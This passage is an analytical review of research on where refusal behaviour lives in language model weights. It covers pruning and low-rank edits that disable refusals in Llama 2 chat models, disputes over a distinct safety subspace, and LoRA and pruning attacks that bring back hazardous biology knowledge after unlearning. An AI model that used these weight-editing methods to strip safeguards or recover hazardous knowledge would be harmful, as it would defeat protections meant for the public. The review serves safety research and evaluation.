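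The researchers then deleted the 10 to 300 heads with the best classifiers. At any given level of task accuracy, this raised attack success less than the set difference did. The probe results suggest this is because information about harm is readable almost everywhere in the model, and a head that carries it doesn't necessarily trigger refusals. However, deleting a head also removes about two million weights at once and leaves the MLP layers alone, while the set difference could pick individual weights from both attention and MLP layers. So we can't tell how much of the set difference's advantage came from better scores and how much from removing weights more selectively and from more parts of the model.

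The MLP layers do seem to matter. Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between the two rankings with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the ten-weight row above, the lists share one weight out of five, so the index is 0.2. For the top 5% of each ranking in the 7B model, the index was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers, so refusal and general ability overlap less in the MLP layers and it is easier to remove one without the other there.

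The overlap is still large across the whole model. The 2.41% row in the table comes from subtracting the top 5% of weights for utility from the top 5% for safety, so 2.59% of all weights are in both sets, an overall Jaccard index of about 0.35. If the two rankings were unrelated, only 0.25% would be in both. More than half of the weights that matter most to refusal are therefore also among those that matter most to ordinary answers, and the method leaves them in place. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety and general ability share their main directions. It also fits Wei and colleagues' result, because a model can stop refusing when it loses only the weights that aren't shared.

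*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how well defined that unshared part is. Li, Su and colleagues repeated the scoring on Llama-2-chat 7B with ten different sets of harmful requests and refusals. They then divided the number of weights selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one. For SNIP, this ratio was 0.29 to 0.42 before the set difference, depending on the threshold, and 0.17 to 0.24 after it. Wanda was more consistent, at 0.57 to 0.72 before and 0.27 to 0.35 after.

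Li, Su and colleagues conclude that the methods don't find one stable safety region. Their measure is strict, since it counts a weight as a disagreement even if nine of the ten runs select it. Ten random selections of this size would share almost no weights, so the runs do have a common core, with a lot of variation around it. Some of that variation depends on the topic of the requests. When each set of requests covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime, the selections overlapped more for topics with similar wording or meaning.

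This matters for interpreting the 2024 results, because Wei and colleagues chose the weights and tested the pruned models using requests from the same collection. The test requests were new to the method but of the same kind, so a model pruned this way might still refuse other kinds. Li, Su and colleagues compared only the lists of weights and did not determine how the overlap relates to a model's behaviour.

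### Deleting the weights that matter least

If high-scoring weights support refusal, low-scoring ones might be useless for it or even work against it. Wei and colleagues tested this by pruning the weights with the lowest safety scores instead of the highest. In the baseline, randomly pruning just 10% of the weights lowered the 7B model's accuracy below 50% and clearly reduced its safety. Pruning the lowest-scoring weights kept accuracy above 50% and made the model slightly harder to attack, both by sampling and with suffixes.

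In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores helped slightly against sampling attacks, but removing those with the lowest Wanda scores made the model easier to attack. The suffix results are hard to interpret for either model. The suffixes were tuned to the weights before pruning, so they may fail simply because those weights changed.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the weights they removed may have been undermining safety. Alternatively, the procedure may make the model more likely to refuse. It ranks weights by their effect on refusals, in this case only on the opening words, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A model left with the weights most important for producing "I am sorry" might well say it more often, even to harmless requests. Counting refusals of harmless requests before and after pruning would help distinguish these explanations.

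### What the attack success rate counted

For all these attack success rates, Wei and colleagues followed earlier work on AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. An answer that changes the subject, repeats the question or turns into nonsense can therefore pass this test without helping with the request.

Pruning without the set difference was a complete success by the phrase rule, since the model no longer refused anything, but its task scores were at the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues note that such pruning can stop a model from writing grammatical text. A low task score exposes the problem in that case, but a model that has lost a third of its advantage over guessing is harder to judge. Some of its "successful" answers may be harmful and others may be rubbish, and both count equally toward the success rate.

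Phrase matching detects Llama 2's refusals well. Li, Su and colleagues compared it with a human reader on 100 requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they tested the unpruned model, which tends to refuse in stock phrases. Wei and colleagues selected weights by their effect on refusals, and using only the opening judgements worked about as well as using the full answers. A model that has lost its usual way of beginning a refusal might still decline in words that phrase matching would miss.

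Answers that are neither refusals nor help are a larger worry. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between not refusing and helping on the same 7B chat model, unpruned. They sent it each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, at a common randomness setting, and counted a request as a success if any of its answers passed. They used several judges, including a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

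| How answers were judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model scoring the content | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed the phrase test were incoherent strings of words related to the request. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. The success rate was 96% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the content judge. Many answers from one of the models, Vicuna, only translated the request back into English.

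These figures show that the phrase rule can double a success rate on this same model, and that it is least reliable when the answers are garbled, which is what damage from pruning would produce. They can't be used to correct the pruning results, because a hundred tries give far more chances for a nonsensical answer to count as a success than one try or five. The content judge's 50% is also relevant to suppression, because the intact model, asked repeatedly in plain words, sometimes gave answers that the judge rated harmful and convincing. Some of the unwanted ability was therefore accessible before any weights were pruned.

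Using a language model instead of a phrase list to judge answers doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested its own yes-or-no judge on harmless prompts, where no attack could have taken place, and the judge reported a successful attack for 61% to 70% of them. On harmful prompts, the share of answers it counted as successful attacks almost exactly matched the share that were not refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that judges agree better with human readers when they break the decision into parts, but answers that neither refuse nor clearly help remain hard to classify.

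Pruning studies can at least check whether the output still makes sense. *Mask2Shield* (2026), which describes a defence against pruning, used one model to judge whether another model's answers stayed valid as the researchers pruned more of its units. All 313 answers were valid with up to 2% of the chosen units removed, 213 were valid at 5%, and none were valid at 10%. The researchers concluded that an attack success rate measured at 10% is not evidence of selective removal of safety. A phrase count might have recorded most of the 313 invalid answers at 10% as successful attacks.

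Wei and colleagues showed that refusal in Llama 2 depends on a small share of the weights, and that it can fail while the model keeps most of its measured ability. They did not measure how much harmful knowledge came out when refusal failed. *CircuitBreak* (2026) later reports that refusal also depends on very small parts of ten newer open models. It judges answers more strictly, using a classifier that reads their content.

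## Removing a few ranks from each weight matrix

Pruning is a poor way to undo a change spread thinly over many weights, like the merged unit in the toy model. Safety training might make such changes, so Wei and colleagues ran a parallel set of experiments on the two Llama 2 chat models. They removed whole directions from the output of each weight matrix instead of deleting single weights.

### Finding the directions a layer uses in refusals

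The method is called ActSVD because it applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to activations. An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, ordered from largest to smallest, with the columns at right angles to one another. The first $r$ products add up to the closest rank-$r$ approximation of the matrix.

Wei and colleagues take one weight matrix $W$ and record every list of numbers that enters it while the model writes its refusals. They ignore the lists that come from the request itself. The recorded lists become the columns of a matrix $X$, so $WX$ holds everything the layer put out during the refusals. The SVD of $WX$ gives a series of output directions, starting with the one that accounts for the most output. If the columns of $U$ are the first $r$ directions, the low-rank copy of the layer is

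$$\widehat W=\Pi W,\qquad \Pi=UU^\top .$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is a projection that keeps the part of an output along the chosen directions and drops the rest. No matrix of rank $r$ reproduces the refusal outputs more closely than $\Pi W$, measured by the sum of squared errors. This follows from the property of the SVD above. Any replacement for $W$ with rank $r$ gives outputs of rank at most $r$, and the closest such outputs are $\Pi WX$, which $\Pi W$ produces.

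The leading directions are the ones the layer uses most during refusals, but they don't necessarily cause refusals. When Wei and colleagues removed only the top direction, out of 4,096, from each matrix of the 7B model, its average accuracy on the six standard tasks fell from 58% to 38%, about the level of guessing. A likely reason is that ActSVD doesn't subtract the average output first, so the top direction may mostly capture what refusals share with all the model's other text.

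The Wanda score has a similar weakness. The SNIP score does depend on the final answer, but Wei and colleagues left out a low-rank version because computing gradients through a projection is difficult.

### Sparing the directions that ordinary answers use

To protect general ability, they ran ActSVD a second time on ordinary instructions and answers. This gives two projections, $\Pi^s$ for safety and $\Pi^u$ for utility. The part of the matrix to remove is

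$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Reading from right to left, $W$ produces an output, $\Pi^s$ keeps the part along the safety directions, and $I-\Pi^u$ drops whatever part of that lies along the utility directions. The edited matrix is $W-\Delta W$. This orthogonal projection is the low-rank counterpart of the set difference.

A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. If $\Pi^s$ keeps six directions, $\Delta W$ therefore has rank at most six. In general, if $W$ has rank $R$ and the two projections leave out $r^u$ and $r^s$ directions,

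$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W)\le\min(r^u,\;R-r^s).$$

A change of such low rank can be written as a LoRA adapter $BA$, so adding an adapter equal to $-\Delta W$ makes the edit. This adapter is computed directly from the two decompositions, unlike the trained adapters that other researchers later used on unlearned models.

A case with two dimensions shows what the projection achieves. Let $W=I$, so the layer passes its input through unchanged. Suppose ordinary answers use the direction $(1,\ 0)$ and refusals use $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The two projections are

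$$\Pi^u=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Pi^s=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\Pi^s$ by $I-\Pi^u$ wipes out its top row, so the edited matrix is

$$W-\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix sends the safety input $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ to $(0.6,\ 0)$. This removes the part of the refusal signal that is separate from ordinary answers and keeps the part they share. But the edit also changes the output for the utility input $(1,\ 0)$ from $(1,\ 0)$ to $(1,\ -0.48)$, so the separation is incomplete.

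For every input, the formula preserves only the part of the output that lies along the utility directions, which here is the first coordinate. An ordinary input can still gain some output in a direction it never used before. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, the size of this side effect is $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. It is zero when the directions are perpendicular or identical and peaks at 0.5 when they are 45 degrees apart, so 0.48 is close to the worst case. The damage such side effects do in a real model has to be measured by experiment.

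### Results on the two Llama 2 models

Wei and colleagues used the same three attack tests as for pruning. They searched over how many safety directions to remove and how many utility directions to spare. The table gives some of their best results. "Rank" is the highest rank the change to each matrix could have.

| Model | Rank | Utility directions spared | Plain | Suffix | Any of five samples | Task accuracy |
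|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6 | 16 | 65% | 98% | 94% | 57% |
| 7B | 6 | 96 | 71% | 97% | 92% | 58% |
| 7B | 96 | 646 | 67% | 100% | 88% | 59% |
| 13B | 120 | 1,370 | 39% | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| 13B | 120 | 720 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 52% |

The second row is the example that the paper discusses, with attack success of 0.71, 0.97 and 0.91 and accuracy of 0.58, the same as before the edit. (Its text has 0.91 for the last test and its table 0.92.)

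The paper's main finding is that fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, are critical for safety. But in the 7B model, a rank-6 change (0.15% of the ranks) weakened refusals about as much as a rank-96 change.

At 58% accuracy, the pruned version of this model still refused 94% of plain harmful requests, while the version with the low-rank edit refused 29%. This difference is consistent with the model's tendency to refuse being spread thinly over many weights but lying along few directions, like the merged unit in the toy model. However, none of the reported low-rank settings raised plain attack success above 71%, while pruning reached 92% with some loss of accuracy.

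The 13B model doesn't fit this pattern. Four of its five reported settings kept accuracy at 60% or more, but plain attack success was only 30% to 41% in those settings. Sparing fewer utility directions raised attack success to 91% but lowered accuracy to 52%. Pruning did slightly better, with 96% attack success and 54% accuracy. The 13B results therefore provide no evidence that refusal is easier to isolate by direction than by weight.

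The change is also larger than "six ranks" suggests. Wei and colleagues edited all seven matrices in each of the 7B model's 32 blocks, so six ranks per matrix add up to 1,344 rank-one products. Each product contains thousands of numbers, and together they can alter almost every weight.

The success rates again come from the phrase rule. Unchanged task accuracy makes widespread nonsense less likely here than after heavy pruning, but it doesn't show that the answers were harmful or correct. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) applied the same kind of projection to the 7B model and reported 87% plain attack success by the phrase rule. Accuracy on a small set of benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 49.3%.

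Wei and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the directions least used in refusals. As with pruning, this made the 7B model slightly harder to attack by repeated sampling. The 13B model improved slightly too, as long as they removed fewer than about 300 directions from each matrix.

They then measured how far the safety and utility directions overlap, using

$$\phi=\frac{\lVert (U^u)^\top U^s\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_u,k_s)},$$

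where $k_u$ and $k_s$ are the numbers of directions in the two sets, and the top of the fraction adds up the squares of all the entries in the product. The score is 0 when the sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. In the two-dimensional example it is $0.6^2=0.36$. With the top 100 directions of each kind, the overlap in the 7B model was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, which matches the result for single weights.

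### A search for directions that belong to safety alone

If a few directions in each of a model's weight matrices affected only its safety, developers could protect them while a customer fine-tunes the model for a new task. Several proposed defences rely on a similar assumption. *LoX* (2025) takes the change that alignment training made to the weights and finds its largest rank-one parts. It defines the safety subspace as the set of all outputs that can be built by combining the columns of these parts. The paper hypothesizes that later fine-tuning makes a model less safe by counteracting these rank-one parts.

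Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such a subspace is specific to safety. An SVD of the weight change from alignment training gave them the top $k$ output directions and a projection $P_k$ onto them. They used it to split the change $\Delta_T$ from later fine-tuning into two parts:

$$\Delta_T=P_k\Delta_T+(I-P_k)\Delta_T .$$

The first part lies along the alignment directions, and the second is perpendicular to them. Adding only one part back to the aligned model shows what that part does.

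They used two random controls. One picked $k$ of the SVD directions at random, and the other took the top $k$ directions of a random matrix. They also measured the "energy" of each part, which is its share of the whole change's sum of squared entries. The energy kept grew in proportion to the number of directions and was about the same for all three choices, whether the training data were useful or harmful. Harmful training therefore did not concentrate its changes in the alignment directions. Because the energies were about equal, any difference in behaviour must come from the direction of a change rather than its size.

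The useful task was a set of mathematics problems, and the researchers measured accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. For the harmful task, they trained on unsafe answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate responses to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Llama-2 7B is the only model both research teams studied. The table shows its results when the researchers kept only the part of the new change that lay along a quarter of the possible directions.

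| Part of the new change kept | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top quarter of alignment directions | 24% | 2.34 |
| Random quarter of the same set | 23% | 1.91 |
| Quarter from a random matrix | 23% | 1.91 |
| Everything | 30% | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along the alignment directions has a large effect, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally. Results from the smaller models support this. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, keeping the top quarter raised mathematics accuracy by 6 points and harmfulness by 0.25, while keeping a random quarter of the same set raised them by 3 points and 0.11.

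The Llama-2 7B results look less equal. The alignment directions made harmful training about three and a half times as effective as random ones did, a rise of 0.60 compared with 0.17. For mathematics, the advantage was one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Qwen-2.5 7B shows a similar pattern, with a clear difference in harmfulness but no advantage for the alignment directions in mathematics. Two models are limited evidence, but these directions may have more to do with safety than with mathematics in larger models.

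The second test asked whether removing the alignment directions could filter the harm out of a weight change learned from both useful and harmful data. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a dataset that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, after which it scored 30% on mathematics and 3.08 on harmfulness. Their table for this test is confusing because its caption describes the first test, and its scores rise across the columns while the text describes a fall. The column for half the directions is the easiest to interpret, since it means the same thing whether the table counts directions kept or removed. In that column, splitting by alignment directions left 25% accuracy and a harmfulness of 2.15. Directions from a random matrix gave the same two scores, so knowing the alignment directions gave no advantage.

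This is the paper's strongest result for Llama 2, although any half of the change preserved half of the gain in mathematics while keeping less than a third of the added harmfulness. Shrinking the change in any direction made the model safer, with a moderate loss in mathematics.

For the third test, the researchers compared the main directions of different weight changes, scoring their overlap with the same formula as $\phi$ above. They included enough directions in each set to capture a fixed share of that change's energy. They then compared the score with the one expected for unrelated sets of the same sizes, which is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions. For example, two unrelated sets of 100 directions among 4,096 would score about 0.024.

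If a safety subspace existed, alignment and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite ways. All the weight changes overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was between those from useful and harmful training. The overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model. This counts against the hypothesis in *LoX* that fine-tuning mainly counteracts the top parts of the alignment change.

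The results held when Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight tests on a Llama-3.2 1B model that they had trained for safety with DPO, and when they applied the projections one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. In two Qwen models, the projections didn't lower general knowledge scores or make the models refuse harmless requests.

The version with safety data only is less convincing. In Llama-2 7B, training the raw model on safe answers only lowered harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. Since this training left the model mostly unsafe, the directions of the change it made may have little to do with refusal in well-trained models.

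### How far the two results conflict

The two papers' experiments address different questions, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Wei and colleagues compute directions from a finished model's activations and remove them from its weights. Ponkshe and colleagues compute directions from the changes made by one round of training and use them to filter the changes made by the next. They did not test ActSVD.

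Both papers find that safety shares its main directions with other abilities, so the orthogonal projection was necessary. As with single weights, removing only the unshared part can still make refusals fail. In the two-dimensional example, the overlap is well above zero, but the safety direction still has a component of 0.8 orthogonal to the utility direction.

The two papers also differ in scale. The successful edits to the 7B model removed at most 6 to 96 directions per matrix. A quarter of the directions is more than a thousand, so a small safety component could be hidden among many unrelated ones. Ponkshe and colleagues tried shares as small as 1%, or about 40 directions in a typical Llama 2 matrix. Keeping only that part of the harmful change raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 1.81, compared with 1.77 or less for the random controls. At that size, the change had almost no effect of any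 kind, so the test couldn't show whether the directions were special.

Breaking refusal is also easier than guarding it. An attacker needs to find only one set of directions on which refusals depend. A defence that protects those directions works only if harmful training acts through them, and the training may bypass them. In the toy model, the correct answer can return because someone removes the −3.2 unit or because training adds a new path worth +3.2. The second change need not resemble the first, so refusals can depend on a few directions even if the overlap between alignment and harmful training is small.

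Ponkshe and colleagues say something similar about activation steering, in which researchers add or remove a direction in a model's activations while it runs. They accept that such methods can find directions that strongly influence refusal in a given model, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training. The ActSVD results show this kind of local influence. They don't establish that such a subspace exists, though the phrase "safety-critical ranks" can suggest that they do.

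*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) directly conflicts with this, making the stronger claim that its safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from the model's general capabilities. Its method, inspired by ActSVD, also derives directions from activations on harmful requests and safe replies, but standardises the activations first. The directions are then used to restore safety to models that have lost it through fine-tuning. Successful repair doesn't prove the claim, because adding back part of the original alignment could improve safety even if that part also affected other abilities. A better test would be to compare that part with equally large random parts of the alignment change, as Ponkshe and colleagues did with later changes.

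*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) supports separation with a different measurement. It trains LoRA adapters for safety and finds that their main directions have almost no similarity to the main directions of the original weights. But it compares only 4 to 20 directions in matrices with thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated sets would also barely overlap. A direction can also be perpendicular to the largest parts of a weight matrix and still matter to what the model can do.

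Another possibility is that safety has its own directions but ordinary methods mix them with others. The negative results from plain SVDs don't rule this out. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that a single direction in a model often represents several unrelated concepts. Its method first breaks the activations into a larger number of simpler features, then builds a low-rank subspace from the ones related to safety.

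The overlap between two sets of directions may also be a poor guide to how removing one affects the other. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found separate low-rank sets of activation directions for different reasons to refuse, and removed them one at a time. Removing the set for requests that are "against policy" lowered the model's preference for refusing harmful requests by 6.71 units of log-probability. Removing the set for harmful requests lowered refusals on policy grounds by only 0.21. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Removing the directions for copyright or sexual content made refusals more common.

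By October 2026, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) had interpreted the research as showing that safety is spread across many directions and subspaces, not confined to a small set of weights. Some defences based on projections can still help, although Ponkshe and colleagues tend to suggest that they are hopeless. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang et al. (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with two such protections. The average harmful score was 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and mathematics accuracy was 28%, compared with 26%.

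The harmful score was 52% without the projector, which stops the new training from shifting the model's activations on harmful prompts. It was only 5.2% without the other protection, which starts the adapter in directions that seem irrelevant to safety. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling which inputs the new change acts on, which doesn't require safety to have its own output directions. In Jain, Lubana and colleagues' small models, the change that safety training made was similarly selective about inputs.

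## Recovering hazardous knowledge from models that had unlearned it

The Llama 2 experiments counted refusals, but a test with right and wrong answers can show how much knowledge comes back. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues used one such test, WMDP-Bio, on pruned models that had apparently unlearned hazardous biology. They also trained LoRA adapters on the same models, using as few as five examples.

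### Three versions of one model

The pruning and LoRA experiments all used Zephyr-7B, which scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers used the public RMU version of the model and trained two others themselves, one with NPO and one with DPO as an example of safety training. Plain NPO ruined the model in early trials, so they added a term to the NPO objective that rewards correct answers on the retain set.

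NPO and DPO train on questions and answers, but the biology forget and retain sets consist of scientific papers, so Łucki and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to turn the papers into multiple-choice questions, about 10,000 for each set. On hazardous questions, DPO trained the model to prefer a stock refusal to the correct option, and NPO trained it to give the correct option a lower probability.

The DPO model had an unusual kind of safety training. WMDP-Bio scoring ignores refusals, so a model that had only learned to refuse could keep its full score. The DPO model's score fell to 27.9%, so its training must also have disrupted how it ranks the answer letters.

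The researchers assumed full access to the weights, and some tests also used a copy of the original model. An attacker with that copy would already have the hazardous knowledge, so those tests are best seen as checks on whether the knowledge survives unlearning. Pruning and LoRA training need only the unlearned model.

### What pruning brought back

As in the Llama 2 study, the method combined SNIP scores with the set difference, this time comparing the forget set with MMLU.

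| Method | Weights deleted | WMDP-Bio before pruning | WMDP-Bio after | Share of loss recovered | MMLU before pruning | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 70% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5% | 40.4% | 31% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 62% | 49.7% | 50.4% |

The pruned RMU model answered about 300 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, although pruning gave it no new text or weight values. Pruning removed only 0.9% of the model's weights, but that is still about 65 million.

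Pruning lowered the RMU model's MMLU score by 0.6 points and the NPO model's by 2.1, but raised the DPO model's by 0.7. The method also used MMLU to compute the utility scores, so it spared weights that this test depends on, and performance on other tasks could fall further.

Łucki and colleagues did not report whether the pruned models could write sensible text about the recovered subjects. This omission matters most for RMU, which makes the model produce gibberish on hazardous topics. When they attacked the RMU model with optimised prompts instead of pruning it, some prompts recovered much of its accuracy without making its writing coherent, and others produced fluent answers that were often wrong.

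The biology results hardly depended on the format of the questions. With the normal chat format, pruning recovered 65% of the loss for RMU, 25% for NPO and 54% for DPO. The results for cybersecurity were much less even:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber before pruning | After pruning | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.7% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| NPO | 32.7% | 33.1% | 42.6% |
| DPO | 33.5% | 33.6% | 42.6% |

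On cybersecurity, pruning almost completely reversed RMU but barely restored any accuracy after NPO or DPO. The paper's summary that pruning raised WMDP scores by at least 10 points for all methods is therefore true only of biology. Łucki and colleagues warn that the cybersecurity results are volatile because unlearning had less accuracy to remove. Still, NPO and DPO had each lowered accuracy by more than nine points, and the standard error is only about one point, so a substantial recovery would have been visible.

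### Whether the deleted weights stored the knowledge or blocked it

The paper describes the deleted weights in two incompatible ways. The methods section says pruning looks for weights that "only contribute to storing hazardous knowledge", while the results section says the same weights are responsible for the loss of that knowledge, and the discussion says they inhibit it. The first description doesn't fit the result, because deleting weights that store hazardous knowledge should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose.

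The confusion comes from SNIP's use of absolute values, which can't distinguish a weight that supports an answer from one that blocks it.

In the toy model, suppose the knowledge path is a single weight that adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and the blocking unit is a single weight that subtracts 3.2. The best wrong answer still scores 0.5. If the model's error changes by $g$ for each point of the correct answer's score, the two weights' SNIP scores are $3g$ and $3.2g$.

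| Weight deleted | Its SNIP score | Correct answer's score afterwards | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.2 | Wrong |
| Knowledge weight | $3g$ | −3.2 | Wrong |
| Blocking weight | $3.2g$ | +3 | Right |
| Both | – | 0 | Wrong |

The two weights look almost equally important, but deleting one restores the answer and deleting the other makes it even less likely. A high score on hazardous text therefore doesn't show whether a weight stores knowledge or blocks it. Accuracy rose after the deletion, so the net effect of the deleted weights must have been to block correct answers. Some of them may still have held knowledge, which could be one reason the RMU model recovered only 70% of the accuracy it had lost.

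The set difference is one likely reason the method found mostly blocking weights even though its score was unsigned. Weights that store hazardous biology probably also help with the biology and medicine questions in MMLU, so the method would spare many of them. Unlearning trains the block not to affect ordinary text, so the weights that produce the block would tend to rank low on MMLU and stay on the list for deletion.

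Trying several thresholds also helps. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pruning with 25 combinations of thresholds and reported the highest accuracy. A search like this supplies the missing sign, because it discards any combination that mostly destroys knowledge. Choosing the best of 25 noisy results inflates the reported figure, but with this many questions the inflation should be no more than about three points, far less than the gains from pruning.

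Dang and colleagues describe the selected weights as contributing only to unlearning, the opposite of "storing", although the scoring method is the same.

### Retraining on harmless biology

Training LoRA adapters recovered more of the hazardous knowledge than pruning did. Łucki and colleagues trained the adapters on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or a collection of Wikipedia articles. The retain set contains general biology and, by definition, none of the hazardous material.

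| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Five forget-set examples | Ten retain-set examples | Share of loss recovered with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 80% |

Training on the ten retain-set examples cost less than two points on MMLU. With 1,000 of them, all three models recovered fully.

Training on harmless text reduces the risk that the training teaches the model the answers. After training on ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly. Ten general biology texts can't contain the answers to 400 questions about dangerous pathogens, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

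This argument depends on the small amount of data, because the adapters were easily large enough to memorise an answer key. They had rank 128 and covered every weight matrix, giving them roughly 335 million trainable parameters, about five times the number of weights pruned from the RMU model.

RMU's mechanism may explain why training on harmless biology text works so well. The RMU model reacted to particular words whatever the purpose of the question, and its answer about protecting oneself from bacteria soon turned into nonsense. An adapter has to suppress this reaction to predict ordinary biology text. Because RMU pushes activations for all hazardous text towards the same random vector, a correction learned on harmless uses of these words may also work for dangerous ones. The same study found that removing one direction per layer from the RMU model's activations restored its accuracy to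 64.7%, which also suggests that RMU blocks the knowledge in a simple, shared way.

### What harmless text can still teach

Training on harmless examples can still teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU adapters on passages of text, but trained the NPO and DPO adapters on multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. The NPO and DPO models had become worse at choosing answer letters during unlearning, and this training gave them practice at choosing correctly.

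DPO does seem to have removed some of this general test-taking skill. The DPO model trained on biology scored 33.5% on cybersecurity questions, down from the original model's 42.6%, and a DPO model trained on cybersecurity scored almost the same, 33.7%. An adapter that restored the ability to pick the right letter would raise the biology score even if it did nothing specific to hazardous biology. The model would still need to know the answers, so the higher score would be evidence of suppression, but the recovered share would partly reflect the repaired test-taking skill.

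The difference in format also makes the three recovery figures hard to compare. It presumably helped the NPO and DPO models, but the RMU model still recovered the most.

Another possibility is that the model learned useful background knowledge from the examples. General biology can help a model rule out wrong options, and unlearning had damaged some of this knowledge. Ten examples are too few for this to explain much, but it is a more serious concern with 1,000. A good control would be to use the same examples to train a model that had never learned hazardous biology, but Łucki and colleagues had no such model.

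They call the retain set "unrelated", although its text comes from the same science as the forgotten subject. Dang and colleagues trained adapters on Wikipedia text instead, and the models' scores stayed substantially below the original. Text close to the forgotten subject seems to work better, perhaps because it activates the block, so that training removes it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers trained a model to forget news articles, then fine-tuned it on general chat data to repair its ability to answer questions. This unexpectedly restored its knowledge of the articles too. The chat data were very unlikely to contain those articles, so relearning is an unlikely explanation. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also reports some recovery after training on ordinary instructions,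 in a three-billion-weight model that had unlearned facts about fictional authors.

A model may still hold knowledge that training on harmless text doesn't restore. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models seemed robust after training on retain data alone but reproduced most of the forgotten content when the training also included forgotten examples. Those examples could have taught the models some of the content again.

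*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces this problem by splitting the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. The researchers had the model unlearn both parts, retrained it on the larger one (80% of the material), and tested it on the other. After unlearning with RMU, retraining raised accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions from 28.7% to 54.6%. The retraining data were hazardous but supplied few of the test answers, so this is better evidence of surviving knowledge than training and testing on the same facts.

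### Replications

Łucki and colleagues tested pruning and LoRA on one model, Zephyr-7B, which has seven billion weights, and used a single version of each method for each subject. The closest replication is by Dang and colleagues, who also used Zephyr-7B but made new versions with RMU, NPO and DPO. They trained the NPO and DPO versions with two ways of preserving performance on the retain set, so the table gives ranges. MMLU scores are from before pruning.

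| Method | MMLU, Łucki and colleagues | Loss recovered by pruning | MMLU, Dang and colleagues | Loss recovered by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.1% | 70% | 57.0% | 81% |
| NPO | 52.1% | 31% | 55.8–56.2% | 77% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 62% | 53.5–53.7% | 70–74% |

Pruning again recovered most of the accuracy that the RMU model had lost, so the main result held. But NPO no longer appeared resistant, and the NPO models recovered slightly more accuracy than the DPO models. Dang and colleagues measured utility on Wikipedia text when choosing which weights to spare, and they did not report MMLU scores after pruning. Some of the higher recovery could therefore have come with a greater loss of general ability.

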